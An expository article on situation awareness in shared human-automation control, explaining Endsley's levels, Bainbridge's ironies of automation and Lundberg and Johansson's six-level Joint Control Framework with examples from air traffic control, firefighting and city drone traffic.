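# Situation awareness at decision points when people and automation share control

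## Situation awareness and shared control: the basic ideas

Situation awareness is what a person knows, at the time of a decision, about what is there, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The idea belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems. Researchers apply it mostly to jobs where the situation keeps changing while the person thinks, such as flying, driving, running a power plant and directing air traffic. Automation now does part of the work in all of these jobs, so the operator (the controller, pilot, driver or supervisor responsible for the process) often has to decide about something a machine has been handling.

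An air traffic controller looks after one block of airspace, called a sector. Software finds a shorter route for one of the aircraft and shows it on her screen, with a button to approve it. She has perhaps half a minute to decide. What does she need to know before she presses the button?

Much of what she needs to know would be the same if a colleague had suggested the route: the aircraft's position, height and speed, the traffic the new route would cross, the weather along the way, and whether the neighbouring sector can take the aircraft at a different point on the boundary. But she needs to know some things only because the proposal came from software. These include whether the program used the latest weather, whether it checks for conflicts with aircraft that have not yet entered the sector, and whether pressing the button sends the new route straight to the cockpit or she must still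 read it out over the radio. If she is wrong about any of these, two aircraft could come too close together.

### Endsley's three levels

The usual definition of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1995 described it as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting them into the near future. The US National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of human factors in air traffic control, uses her definition. For example, a controller perceives that one aircraft is flying east at 33,000 feet and another is flying north at the same height. She understands that their routes cross and that height will not keep them apart. She projects that they will come into conflict in a few minutes if both carry on as they are.

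People do not always move through these levels one at a time. An experienced controller may see "a conflict" straight away, where a beginner sees two aircraft and has to work out that they conflict. The National Research Council places five steps between an event and the controller's response (selecting what to attend to, perceiving it, situation awareness, planning, acting) and adds that a controller can skip steps or go back. What she already understands also guides where she looks next. The Council's model puts perception before situation awareness, while Endsley's definition includes perception in it. The difference is minor, but it shows that the boundary of the concept is partly a matter of convention.

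Ideally, according to the same study, a controller knows the present and future paths of every aircraft in the sector, the traffic about to arrive, the weather, the state of the equipment, and how all of this bears on her goals and limits, such as the required distance between aircraft. Most of this is irrelevant to any one decision. For example, an aircraft leaving the far side of the sector doesn't affect the shorter route. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether someone has the awareness a particular decision requires than whether she has situation awareness in general.

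### Mental models, attention and workload

One of three ideas easily confused with situation awareness is the mental model, a person's lasting knowledge of how a system works. An air traffic controller knows the terrain, the air routes, the shape of her sector and how steeply different types of aircraft can climb. When she returns from two weeks' holiday, her mental model is mostly intact, but she has no situation awareness until she looks at the traffic. She needs the model to make sense of what she sees, since she can't project the path of a climbing aircraft without some idea of how such aircraft climb. Some writers also use "mental model" for the operator's changing picture of the moment, which makes it hard to say that a person has the lasting knowledge but lacks the current facts.

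Attention is selecting what to look at or listen to. Awareness depends on attention, but people can look at something without taking it in. Managers of industrial plants used to make operators keep a written log of instrument readings to keep them attentive. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that this often fails because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

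Workload is the effort that a job requires. It rises when events are frequent or complex, and falls when the operator expects them or has met them many times before. Workload and awareness can vary separately. A busy controller can put off minor tasks and keep a good grasp of the traffic that matters, while an operator with almost nothing to do may know very little about the process in front of him. A single event can also take little effort to handle but a lot to detect. When a pilot reads back an instruction wrongly, the controller can correct the mistake in a few words, but to catch it she has to listen closely to every readback, nearly all of which are right.

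### Stages, levels and the degree of automation

"Automation" covers both a radar display that colours certain aircraft yellow and an autopilot that lands the aeroplane. To compare such different systems, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that automation can do four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. These stages roughly follow what a person would do by hand.

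The stage being automated does not determine how much authority the operator keeps. Sheridan and William Verplank had already described a scale of authority for decisions in 1978. At a low level, the computer offers a set of options. At a higher level, it picks one and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it, and at the highest level it decides and acts alone. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes the two ends of such a scale. In fully manual operation, a person performs the function continuously, with no machine control. In total automation, the machine even monitors its own work, and the operator receives only the end product. The report also proposes a separate scale for automation that acquires and integrates information. This seems right, since a scale designed for decisions is of little use for describing a program that only filters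 a radar picture.

In the controller's sector, stages and authority might combine as follows.

| Stage | Software with little authority | Software with much authority |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Highlights aircraft near the new route and leaves the rest visible | Hides every aircraft it classes as irrelevant |
| Analysing it | Draws the likely path of each aircraft | Reports only "conflict" or "no conflict" |
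| Choosing an action | Lists several possible routes | Picks one route and uses it unless the controller objects in time |
| Carrying it out | Fills in the message to the pilot for the controller to send | Sends the message |

Designers can set each row more or less separately. For example, software may find every conflict while the controller solves them all by hand. But in practice, a system that chooses actions usually also gathers and analyses the information.

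Researchers often use the degree of automation as a single measure of how automated a system is. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree of automation if it has more authority within a stage, if its work extends to a later stage, or both. For example, software that picks a route and uses it unless the controller objects ranks above software that lists routes, which ranks above software that only draws the likely paths of the aircraft.

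This yields only a rank order, and some systems cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose one program hides irrelevant aircraft and gives the controller no way to bring them back, while another hides nothing and suggests a single route that she is free to ignore. The first has much authority at an early stage and the second has little authority at a late one. We cannot use the rule to tell which is more automated, because it doesn't specify how to weigh stage against authority. The ranks also have no defined distances between them. The step from rank one to rank two may add a small convenience, while the step from two to three may let the automation make the decision instead of the operator. An experiment can therefore show that awareness falls as the degree of automation rises, but not how much it falls per unit of automation. For the same reason, a "medium" degree in one laboratory may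 not resemble a "medium" degree in another, and advice to prefer medium automation is of little use unless it comes with a description of what the operator still does.

### Joint control

Control rooms are more complicated than the descriptions above, which assume one machine with one setting. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, describe operators who work with several automated systems at once. Some of these systems were added later, not all of them exchange information, and the authority of each may change during a shift. The operator may also act on the process directly while automation is acting on it. Joint control is a convenient name for this arrangement, in which people and automation control one process together and the division of work between them can change.

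Control can shift abruptly. When a ground proximity warning system sounds "pull up" in a cockpit, the pilot has no real choice but to obey, and Lundberg and Johansson observe that the technical system is in effect controlling the pilot at that moment. They call a moment when the operator does have a real choice a decision point. The decision can concern anything from the speed of one aircraft to what kind of situation is going on, and they divide this range into six levels.

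Their work builds on that of Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who argued from 1983 onwards that a person and a machine doing a job together form a "joint cognitive system" whose performance has to be judged as a whole. Studying the controller and the software separately will not show how well the two will direct traffic together. Hollnagel and Woods were reacting against a tradition that began in 1951 with Paul Fitts's lists of what people do better and what machines do better, which a designer could use to assign each task to the better party.

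Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse when a computer helped with decisions. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and they also had to check the computer. Nobody could have predicted this result by testing only the computer's advice. One study does not show how common the pattern is, but it is enough to rule out the assumption that good advice always improves a competent person's results.

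An operator's own awareness still matters when the person and the automation are viewed as one system, because the operator is the one who acts. The joint view adds that whether her knowledge is good enough depends on what the machine is doing. An air traffic controller who knows roughly where each aircraft is may know enough while software keeps them apart, but far too little a minute later when that task is hers.

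### Bainbridge's ironies and two effects on awareness

Bainbridge, who had this kind of handover in mind, argues that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, especially the rare and difficult cases. Operators used to stay able to handle these cases by practising on the easy, everyday work that the machine now does. Better automation may therefore leave the operator less prepared for when it stops working.

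She was writing mainly about process plants. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a beginner when he has to take over, which is likely to be when something is already wrong with the plant.

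Automation also makes operators less aware of the current state of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from automation has no time to do this, and has to act on very little information until he has had time to check and think. But Bainbridge recognized that even perfect awareness of the earlier state would be useless when a failure runs its course within seconds and without warning. Only an automatic response can deal with such a failure.

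Another irony is that companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, then ask a person to check that it is deciding correctly. The operator cannot redo the calculation in time and, Bainbridge wrote, can only judge at some "meta-level" whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. This requires different knowledge from making the decisions by hand. The operator needs to know what correct behaviour looks like, what criteria the computer applies, and which situations it cannot handle.

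Automation can affect awareness in two ways. It can weaken awareness that the operator still needs. The controller would once have known the traffic along the new route because she had been directing it herself, but now software has directed it for twenty minutes and she must approve the route without that knowledge. Automation can also change what she needs to be aware of. She may no longer have to remember each small heading correction, but she does have to know how old the program's weather data are and which mode it is in, since the same button may do different things in different modes. The National Research Council foresaw in 1997 that controllers might have to keep track of their equipment's modes, and perhaps also of whether the ground or the cockpit was responsible for keeping aircraft apart at a given moment.

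The remedy depends on whether automation has weakened the operator's awareness or changed what she needs to know. In the first case, she may need more practice or a larger part in the work. In the second, more practice at the old task will not help much, and she may need a display of what the software is doing and why. It is not always obvious which has happened. For example, a controller who cannot say how fast an aircraft is flying has lost something important if she is about to space the next arrival behind it herself, but probably nothing if the software is going to hold that spacing for the next ten minutes and does so reliably.

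## Decision points and the six levels of control

What an operator needs to know depends on the decision she faces, so we need a way to describe when decisions come up, what they are about, and what the operator can see and do at the time. Lundberg and Johansson offer a method for this, the Joint Control Framework, in a paper published online in 2020 and in print in 2021. An analyst uses the method to chart what the operator perceived, decided and did during an episode of work, such as a few minutes in a control tower.

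Besides decision points, the chart has perception points, where the operator can receive information about the process, and action points, where she can affect it. These points are defined by what the operator can do, so an analyst may mark moments when she could have learned something from a display as well as moments when she actually looked at one.

In some work the operator sets the timing of decision points. A typist, for example, can pause without harm because the text waits for her. But aircraft keep moving while an air traffic controller thinks, so the traffic largely determines when she can usefully look, decide and act. Organisations can also set the timing, for instance by holding decision meetings at fixed hours.

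Operators also work from an event horizon, the stretch of expected events and plans already in motion that they can see ahead. Lundberg (2015), in *Situation awareness systems, states and processes*, gives an example from recordings of controllers in a Swedish tower simulator. At 10:43 a controller planned a take-off for 10:53 and wrote the time on the flight strip, a slip of paper with the flight's details. Landings, vehicles crossing the runway and other plans then had to fit around that take-off. At 10:49 the controller and an assistant discussed how long the aircraft would take to reach its holding point, and a minute later they gave an arriving aircraft a new course to bring it in sooner. Their event horizon reached about ten minutes ahead. In less predictable work it may be much shorter, or it may split into alternative possibilities.

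### Mapping the processes

The analyst first decides which processes, people and machines to include, and who controls what. An air traffic controller with two aircraft on her screen has two processes to control. If both aircraft need the same runway, the processes depend on each other until one aircraft is out of the way. Much of her job is to combine them into a single plan, and Lundberg and Johansson think that whether one person can manage a situation depends largely on whether they can combine its processes in this way.

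Disturbances also need some thought at this stage. Snow on the runway may simply be a disturbance that delays landings, or it may be a process in its own right, which the airport controls by sending out ploughs.

Mapping the processes also shows where the operator could intervene. In another of Lundberg's simulator recordings, the inexperienced pilot of a small aircraft misunderstood an instruction and turned across the path of an arriving jet. Lundberg ran this scenario twice, with different people in the controller's position. In one run the controller told the jet to turn, which solved the problem at once. In the other the controller repeated the instruction to the small aircraft, but the pilot still did not understand it, and the controller regained control only by turning the jet about 15 seconds later. In both runs the controller told the aircraft to turn only about two seconds after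 looking at it, so the controllers probably acted on recognition and did not compare alternatives. The runs illustrate that one conflict can have action points in more than one process, and that some of these may work better than others, although two runs can't show that turning the jet is generally better.

A single operator may also be running several processes. Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains*, charted one episode each from air, ship and train traffic, separating the operator's general watch over the traffic from the work on one particular problem. In each episode, information about the problem had been available for some time before the operator noticed it. The train controller, for instance, had overlooked a signal that should have changed from stop to go, and found out when the driver of the waiting train telephoned.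 The researchers concluded that the core difficulty in all three episodes was shifting between the general watch and the particular problem, which they could not have seen if they had drawn the operator's work as a single process.

### The six levels

Next, the analyst works out what each decision is about. The six levels of cognitive control run from the most concrete, level 1, to the most abstract, level 6. Suppose a fire brigade goes out to a burning warehouse. (Lundberg and Johansson also use emergency response as their example, and some of the details below are theirs.)

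At level 1, physical objects, decisions concern single things and their properties, such as where a fire engine is and how much water it carries. This level also includes physical action, such as the small corrections a driver makes to keep the engine in its lane.

Level 2, implementations, covers assigning particular resources to particular jobs at a particular time and place. For example, the officer in charge sends these four firefighters, with this equipment, through the north door now. The driver's choice of when to overtake a car on the way to the fire was also a level 2 decision.

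Level 3, generic plans, concerns procedures and functions that would be the same with another crew at another fire, such as searching a smoke-filled building with a team in breathing apparatus. Levels 2 and 3 differ roughly in when the decision can be made. A brigade can write down its search procedure years before the fire, but nobody can choose the right door until they see the building. The distinction isn't strict, because Lundberg and Johansson also allow for some implementation decisions ahead of time.

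Level 4 covers values, which include trade-offs, priorities, and the abstract measures people use to weigh them. One such measure is preparedness, the brigade's capacity to respond to further emergencies, which a computer can calculate and show as colours on a map. Sending another engine to the warehouse helps there but lowers preparedness elsewhere, and the officer has to decide how to balance the two.

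Level 5, effects, concerns the overall goals of the activity and the reason the system exists. For a fire brigade, that reason may be to keep people safe. If the officer gives up on the warehouse and turns to evacuating the houses next door, she has made a level 5 decision.

Level 6 is the frame, the operator's understanding of what kind of situation is going on. A frame brings goals, plans and typical actions with it. Firefighters normally see a fire as something to contain and put out, but a person could also see it as a natural event to leave alone, a danger to run away from, or a way of getting rid of rubbish. Recognising a familiar situation is usually easy, and it gives the operator a detailed event horizon because she knows how such situations tend to go. Recognition is much harder when a situation looks familiar at first and then takes a surprising turn. If the officer learns that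 the warehouse is full of chemicals that react with water, she is dealing with a different kind of fire, and the plan that was right a minute ago may now be dangerous.

Lundberg and Johansson also group the levels in pairs. The top pair covers why, the middle pair what, and the bottom pair how. But the labels "what" and "how" are swapped in the detailed table at the end of their paper, so the numbers and names of the levels are a safer guide than the pairs.

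Operators need not work through the levels in order. Rasmussen's "decision ladder", an older model that Lundberg and Johansson draw on, includes shortcuts from a partly understood situation straight to a known procedure. An experienced officer, for example, may see the colour of the smoke and order everyone out without considering goals or trade-offs.

The levels describe what a decision is about, not who makes it or how much authority a machine has. A program with a script for one specific movement works at level 2, and a program that can adapt a general script to different circumstances works at level 3. Either program might act alone or wait for the operator's approval.

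### Where the levels come from

Lundberg and Johansson built the six levels from three older bodies of theory. One is the abstraction hierarchy of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, which describes a technical system from its physical parts up to its purpose. In a power plant, for example, a pipe carries water, the water helps cool the plant, cooling keeps the plant's heat in balance, and the plant exists to supply electricity. An analyst can follow these links up to see how a broken pipe would affect the electricity supply, or down to see which parts the supply depends on.

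Hollnagel and Woods's extended control model describes the operator's activity at four levels. The lowest is tracking, which for a cyclist means correcting small deviations from the intended line and speed. Regulating means choosing that line and speed, for example to overtake another cyclist. Monitoring means checking the plan and whether it needs changing, and targeting means setting the overall goals. A person can do all four at once.

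In Rasmussen's model, people control a process by building a structure around it, such as a plant with pipes and valves, and adjusting that structure, whereas in Hollnagel and Woods's model they control it by acting on it continually. Lundberg and Johansson observe that much real work falls in between. They compare it to canoeing down rapids, where the paddler steers but the river also carries the canoe. An analyst who had to pick one model at the start would describe only part of such work.

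The third source is Lundberg's version of situation awareness theory. Lundberg argued in 2015 that "comprehension" in Endsley's version conflates the kind of situation the operator takes this to be (the frame) with what particular facts mean within that frame (their implications). Separating them makes it possible to describe an operator who interprets every fact correctly within the wrong frame. Lundberg's account therefore has frames, implications and objects, plus the event horizon.

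The table shows how Lundberg and Johansson line up the three sources.

| Level | Abstraction hierarchy | Extended control model | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | No equivalent | No equivalent | What might be going on? |
| 5. Effects | Functional purpose | Targeting | What is going on, within one specific frame? |
| 4. Values | Abstract function | Targeting | What about it? (concerns such as risk) |
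| 3. Generic plans | Generalized function | Monitoring | What about it? (expected events) |
| 2. Implementations | Physical function | Regulating | What can we see? (objects and cues) |
| 1. Physical objects | Physical objects | Tracking | What can we see? (objects and cues) |

The abstraction hierarchy supplies the lower five levels almost unchanged. To fit the other two sources to it, Lundberg and Johansson split targeting into effects and values, and each of the three kinds of awareness in two. They call both changes tentative. They also added the sixth level, framing, because a description of a plant or activity assumes that it is the right one to think about, and people settle that question when they frame the situation. The event horizon concerns time and runs along the other axis of the chart rather than forming a level.

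The six levels are a reasonable way to reconcile three vocabularies that overlap a great deal, but the case for them rests on the similarity of the older models and their long use. Lundberg and Johansson present no experiment showing that operators' decisions fall naturally into six groups rather than five or seven.

### The Score

The last step is to chart the points over time. Lundberg and Johansson call their chart the Score, and it looks a little like sheet music. It has six horizontal lines, one for each level, with level 1 at the bottom, and time runs from left to right. The analyst places each perception, decision and action point on the line for its level, at the time it occurs. Each process can have its own Score, and the analyst can stack several to see where two processes need attention at the same time.

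Lundberg and Johansson place each point at the level of what the control or display stands for in the process. They don't put everything an operator does with an interface on the bottom line just because buttons and levers are physical objects. Suppose an operator has to balance speed and safety, which is a decision at level 4. If she has a lever that sets the balance the automation should aim for, the action point is also at level 4. If the lever only sets the speed of one vehicle, the action point is at level 1, and she has to work out which speeds would produce the balance she wants. Similarly, a display may show her a calculated measure of risk at level 4, or only the positions of the vehicles at level 1.

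A vertical gap between points therefore shows work that the operator must do in her head. Sometimes there is no gap, as in a design for managing city drone traffic where the operator sees congestion on a map and sets a limit on it directly. This is the ideal of having the right information at the right time, but Lundberg and Johansson doubt that any designer could achieve it throughout. The designer would have to foresee every decision, including those prompted by a sudden change in the weather or an unexpected object on the runway.

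### Feedback and feed-forward

The order of the points shows what kind of control the operator is using. In feedback control, she sees how the process is doing and then decides how to correct it. In feed-forward control, she acts on what she expects, before there is anything to correct. Lundberg mentions a crisis exercise in which participants worked out that a power cut would affect the wastewater system and moved generators to key places before it did.

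Feedback control appears on the Score as a perception point followed by a decision point. In feed-forward control, the decision comes first, and the perception that could confirm or contradict it comes later. An operator who made a new decision after every perception would be using an extreme form of feedback control, and her behaviour would look erratic.

Every decision comes after some perceptions and before others, so the analyst has to be careful about which points belong together. The people who moved the generators had already perceived the power cut. Their decision still counts as feed-forward because it came before any sign of trouble in the wastewater system, the process they were trying to protect.

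### A landing clearance, point by point

In Lundberg and Johansson's main worked example, a controller in a simulated airport tower gives an aircraft permission to land. The exchange is short and routine. The numbers in the table are the levels at which they place each decision point.

| Step | What the controller perceives | What the controller decides | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
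| Aircraft on radar | Its position and call sign (1) | This is an aircraft ready to land (6) | Nothing yet |
| Wind check | The wind reading (1) | Whether the wind fits the plan for this landing (3) | Tells the pilot the wind (1) |
| Runway scan | A series of places along the runway (1) | Whether the runway is clear (2) | Nothing yet |
| Clearance | Nothing new | The aircraft is clear to land (6) | Tells the pilot to go ahead (3) and on which runway (1) |

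The controller first reads a call sign and a position from a label on the radar display, and recognises from these that the aircraft is ready to land. This is a decision about what kind of situation it is, so it goes on level 6. Recognising the situation also brings a familiar procedure to mind, so the controller looks at the wind next.

A wind reading means little without the plan. The same wind may be harmless for a landing in one direction and a problem in the other. The controller therefore has to compare it with the intended landing, at level 3, before passing it on to the pilot. The runway scan takes several perception points, because the controller has to look along the whole runway. Whether it is clear is a question about this particular runway now, which makes it a decision at level 2. (Lundberg and Johansson treat the scan and the clearance as one step. The table separates them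 to make the points easier to follow.)

All perception takes place at level 1, and the decisions are at levels 2, 3 and 6. No display in this tower shows that an aircraft is ready to land or that the runway is clear, so the controller has to infer both from objects and readings. Levels 4 and 5 involve no decisions, presumably because the goals and priorities of a routine landing are already fixed. Lundberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in their episodes from air, ship and train traffic, where operators perceived things at low levels and interpreted them at higher ones. The main exception was a tool that warns air traffic controllers of future conflicts and presents its information at level 2.

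The timing is clearer in Lundberg's earlier account of a landing clearance in the tower simulator. The controller wore eye-tracking glasses in a deliberately busy scenario, with aircraft in the air and on the ground and calls coming in by radio and telephone. The controller looked straight from the aircraft's label to the wind display and then to the runway, without searching or looking at anything else. The controller read the wind out to the pilot, who repeated it back, and then gave the clearance while still scanning the runway.

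So the controller decided before making the last of the observations meant to support the decision. A vehicle at the far end of the runway would have forced the controller to withdraw the clearance. Lundberg describes this as a mixture of feedback and feed-forward control. The controller checked the aircraft, the wind and part of the runway before speaking, but expected the rest of the runway to be empty.

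The controller also gave the clearance about two minutes before the landing. A runway that is clear now may not be clear in two minutes, so someone has to keep watching it. The controller's awareness at the decision point was therefore good enough for giving the clearance but would not stay good enough for the landing. Giving the clearance also put very little load on memory, since the controller used each piece of information almost as soon as it came in. Memorising the wind ten minutes earlier would not have helped, because it could have changed.

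We can be fairly confident about the perception and action points, because the eye tracker recorded where the controller looked and the microphones recorded what the controller said. Lundberg inferred the decisions from what happened next. Even the perceptions involve some inference. Lundberg argues that the controller must have taken in the wind, because the controller passed it on to the pilot. This is plausible, but Bainbridge's plant operators wrote down instrument readings without noticing what they were, which suggests that people can repeat a number without understanding it. Lundberg also chose the excerpt because it was short and clear, so it shows how such a description works but not how controllers usually give clearances.

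### Validation, and the problem of judgement

Lundberg and Johansson say that nobody had yet validated the framework by using it in a completed design cycle, from analysis to finished system. They also had not measured how difficult or time-consuming it is to use compared with other methods. They thought that people could analyse short episodes by hand but might need software for longer ones, or for those with many simultaneous processes. The software is still in development, according to the research group's Linköping University web page, *Human-AI/Automation Joint Control*.

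A separate worry is that assigning a level takes judgement, so analysts may disagree. For example, in 2015 Lundberg treated "the aircraft is clear to land" mainly as an implication of the empty runway, within an existing frame, and added that the clearance also shifted the frame from approach to landing. The later paper treats the same conclusion simply as a decision at level 6. Both readings are defensible, but implications correspond to levels 3 and 4 in the later scheme, so the later paper places the conclusion at least two levels higher, even though the two papers share an author.

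The 2024 study of three kinds of traffic shows how analysts deal with this in practice. Experienced operators spent ten minutes writing their actions and decisions on sticky notes. They then arranged the notes on a shared timeline, and a moderator helped them choose the levels. Researchers who knew each kind of traffic later refined the charts and discussed any points that seemed to be on the wrong level with a specialist in the method. They also added new kinds of point, including one for when the operator draws a conclusion from what she has seen and one for when a problem first becomes visible.

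This is a sensible procedure for producing a good chart, but it can't show whether the levels are reliable. Testing that would require several analysts to chart the same episode separately and compare results before discussing them. No published study seems to have done this. The researchers considered their approach successful, but warned that they had only one episode from each kind of traffic and that the timing in their charts was inexact because they had worked from discussions rather than observation.

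Lundberg, Duchevet and Spyrou used the levels again in a 2026 article that assessed six concepts for digital assistants in aviation through online workshops. They found that the levels helped to show what a person or machine controls, as well as which of them has control. This is some evidence that the framework is useful. However, Lundberg helped to create it and is an author of all the studies described here, so a test by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

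Some conclusions depend on the exact levels more than others. If another analyst moved the wind decision from level 3 to level 2, or "clear to land" from level 6 to level 3, the tower controller would still be perceiving at one level and deciding at a higher one. Only the decision about whether the runway is clear, already at level 2, might drop to the same level as the perceptions. But if a designer gave operators one display for level 2 decisions and another for level 3 decisions, a one-level disagreement could put information on the wrong display.

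## What an operator must know for each level of decision

Lundberg and Johansson connect their chart to situation awareness by claiming that decision points are what require it, and that the level of a decision indicates which kind. For example, a fire officer deciding how many engines to keep in reserve needs to know how well the rest of the city is covered, but knowing the water pressure in one hose is unlikely to help her. Lundberg and Johansson make this claim in a few lines near the end of their paper and do not list the awareness each level requires, but such a list is fairly easy to derive from their descriptions.

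The examples in the table below come from drone traffic over a city. *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius, 2021) points out that an air traffic controller can manage only about 7 to 15 ordinary aircraft in a sector at once, while a city may have hundreds of drones in the air. A drone traffic operator would therefore work mostly with groups of drones and with tools such as geofences, which are virtual boundaries that some or all drones must not cross.

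| Level | Question to decide | What the operator needs to know | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation is this? | What else it could be, and which signs would tell the possibilities apart | Are these drones late because of heavy traffic or because of a fault in the navigation system? |
| 5. Effects | What are we trying to achieve? | Which goals are at stake and who is entitled to set them | Should the city aim for faster deliveries or quieter streets? |
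| 4. Values | How much is enough, and what is it worth giving up? | The present value of a measure, its limit, and the cost of changing it | Is this district too congested? |
| 3. Generic plans | Which type of solution fits? | The available procedures and what each one assumes | Should crossing streams of drones fly at different heights or around a geofence? |
| 2. Implementations | Where, when and with what? | The place, the timing, and the limits of the particular equipment | Where should the edge of this geofence run, given how widely these drones turn? |
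| 1. Physical objects | What should happen to this object? | Its position, speed and condition | Should this drone pass to the left of the crane? |

Sensors can supply most of what the operator needs to know for the decisions in the bottom rows. For those in the higher rows, she also needs to know what people want and which explanations have not been ruled out, which is harder to show on a screen.

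### Objects, implications, frames and timing

In *Situation awareness systems, states and processes*, Lundberg divides the content of awareness into objects, implications and frames, all placed along an event horizon. Suppose a fire brigade's ladder truck is out at a fire. The truck is an object. The dispatcher's frame may be that preparedness in the truck's home area is temporarily lower, and how far it has dropped is an implication. If the dispatcher then hears that the truck will be free in twenty minutes, this adds detail to the frame without changing it.

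The event horizon adds timing to what the operator must know. In the tower recording, the controller had planned at 10:43 for an aircraft to take off at 10:53. At 10:47, one aircraft was about to land and two more had just entered the airspace around the airport. The controller decided to slow one of the two so that they would not land too close together. The radar showed where all the aircraft were, but not that one still on the ground would need the runway at 10:53. The controller had written that plan on a flight strip. A controller who knew every position and speed but had forgotten the plan could easily have brought an arrival in at the wrong moment.

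Endsley's definition covers some of this, since it includes projection into the near future. Lundberg objects that "near" is vague and that researchers should study the work to find out how far ahead people look. This timescale can differ even within one organisation. Lundberg cites a study of emergency services in which the staff behind the scenes worked to a different timescale from the crews at the front. In the drone study's main scenario, the operator has to remember during the afternoon that an evening football match will need a no-fly zone over the stadium.

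Timing also affects whether the operator has to store a piece of information. The tower controller who gave the landing clearance could use the wind reading at once, but had to keep the planned take-off time for ten minutes, so it made sense to write it down.

### A missed object and a wrong frame

The train controller who overlooked a stop signal had missed an object. When the driver of the waiting train telephoned, the controller easily understood why. Missing an object is often a simple error to correct once something draws attention to it, because the operator already knows what the object means.

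A wrong frame is harder to correct, because it affects where the operator looks and how she interprets what she finds. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. They concluded that the system had too much water, when water was actually escaping through a valve that had stuck open. No procedure had been written for this situation. Rasmussen quotes the operators' testimony to Congress in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). One explained that he had interpreted the gauge using the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents that the designers had anticipated. Another said that several procedures had seemed possible and "we were still trying to determine which procedure to go by".

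These operators had already seen the reading, so a larger or brighter gauge would not have helped them. They needed a second explanation for it and a way to choose between the two. One clue was that the pressure had fallen while the water level rose, which does not fit a system that is simply too full.

Lundberg describes two reasons people fail to question a frame. They may never have imagined that such a situation could occur, or they may be unable to accept that it is occurring, perhaps because it is unusual or inconvenient. He calls the range of alternative accounts that people keep in mind "buffering" awareness. A decision at level 6 requires this awareness, among other things, and an operator can lack it even when she knows the state of every object in front of her.

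One of these failures can cause the other. A fire officer who misses an object, such as a chemical hazard sign on a warehouse door, goes on treating the fire as an ordinary one. A person and a machine can also have different frames. One tool for air traffic controllers predicts conflicts by projecting aircraft along their flight plans, but a change in the wind can make a predicted conflict disappear. In their study of three kinds of traffic, Lundberg and colleagues warn that if the operator and the system have different frames for a situation, each may counteract the other.

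### Judging congestion in drone traffic

Lundberg and Johansson's design for city drone traffic shows congestion as a heat map. When the operator sets a limit, automation keeps to it by letting fewer drones take off. The numbers in the following version are invented.

A district one kilometre across can safely hold 50 drones, 25 at each of two heights, and the city wants it to be no more than 80 per cent full. At five o'clock it contains 45 drones, and the heat map shows it in red at 90 per cent. The operator sets the limit to 80 per cent, and the automation blocks take-offs until only 40 drones are left. To make this decision, she needs to know how full the district is, how full it should be, and roughly how many deliveries the limit will delay, but not where any particular drone is.

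Suppose the heat map is missing and she sees only 200 moving dots across the city, each labelled with its height. She still has to make a level 4 decision about whether the district is too congested, but all her information is at level 1. She has to pick out the dots in the district, work out which are staying and which are passing through, and compare the total with a capacity she has memorised. If she takes a second over each dot, counting 45 drones takes 45 seconds. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 675 metres in that time, about two thirds of the way across the district, so her count is out of date by the time she finishes. An experienced operator might judge the crowding at a glance, but probably not well enough to tell 80 per cent from 90.

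Lundberg and Johansson describe this as inference upwards. The operator may also have to go downwards, from a summary to the facts behind it. Half an hour later, the heat map shows the district as exactly 80 per cent full, but a delivery company reports that its drones keep swerving to avoid others. The operator begins to doubt the map and checks the figures behind it. There are 28 drones at the lower height and 12 at the upper one, so the lower height is 112 per cent full and the upper 48 per cent. If she moves eight drones up, each height will be at 80 per cent and she will not have to refuse any more flights.

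The map was correct, but its averaging hid an important difference. A list of 40 drone positions would not have made this obvious, because the operator also had to know that the program combined the two heights into one number. Lundberg and Johansson argue that in such cases she needs to see how the levels relate as well as the information at each level. Showing this is one aim of transparency, the display of what automation is doing and why.

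The operator would also have to reason downwards if the display were at level 4 but her controls were at level 1. For example, if she could see that the district was too full but could only ground drones one at a time, she would have to predict which ones were worth grounding. Grounding a drone bound for the upper height would not reduce crowding at the lower height.

With a heat map, the operator no longer has to count, but she occasionally has to check the summary. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the summary is misleading and whether she can tell when it is. In this example, she had a reason to check only because a company happened to complain.

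### Skills, rules and knowledge

"Levels of cognitive control" has a second meaning in this field. Rasmussen and Vicente, in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, use the phrase for a scheme from Rasmussen's 1983 paper. Its three levels depend on how familiar the person is with the task. Rasmussen pairs each level with a different use of information and illustrates all three with a meter that shows the flow through a pipe.

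| Level | How the operator works | How she uses information | With the flowmeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Makes smooth, practised movements without conscious attention | As a signal, a quantity to follow continuously | Keeps adjusting the flow to hold the needle at its target |
| Rule | Applies a stored rule to a familiar situation | As a sign, a cue for a particular action | Sees a flow reading although the valve is closed, and recalibrates the meter |
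| Knowledge | Reasons about how the system works because no rule fits | As a symbol, evidence about what is going on inside the system | Sees the same reading after recalibrating, and suspects a leak |

The meter is the same in every row. Rasmussen argues that whether a reading serves as a signal, a sign or a symbol generally depends on the operator's intentions and expectations, not on the form of the display.

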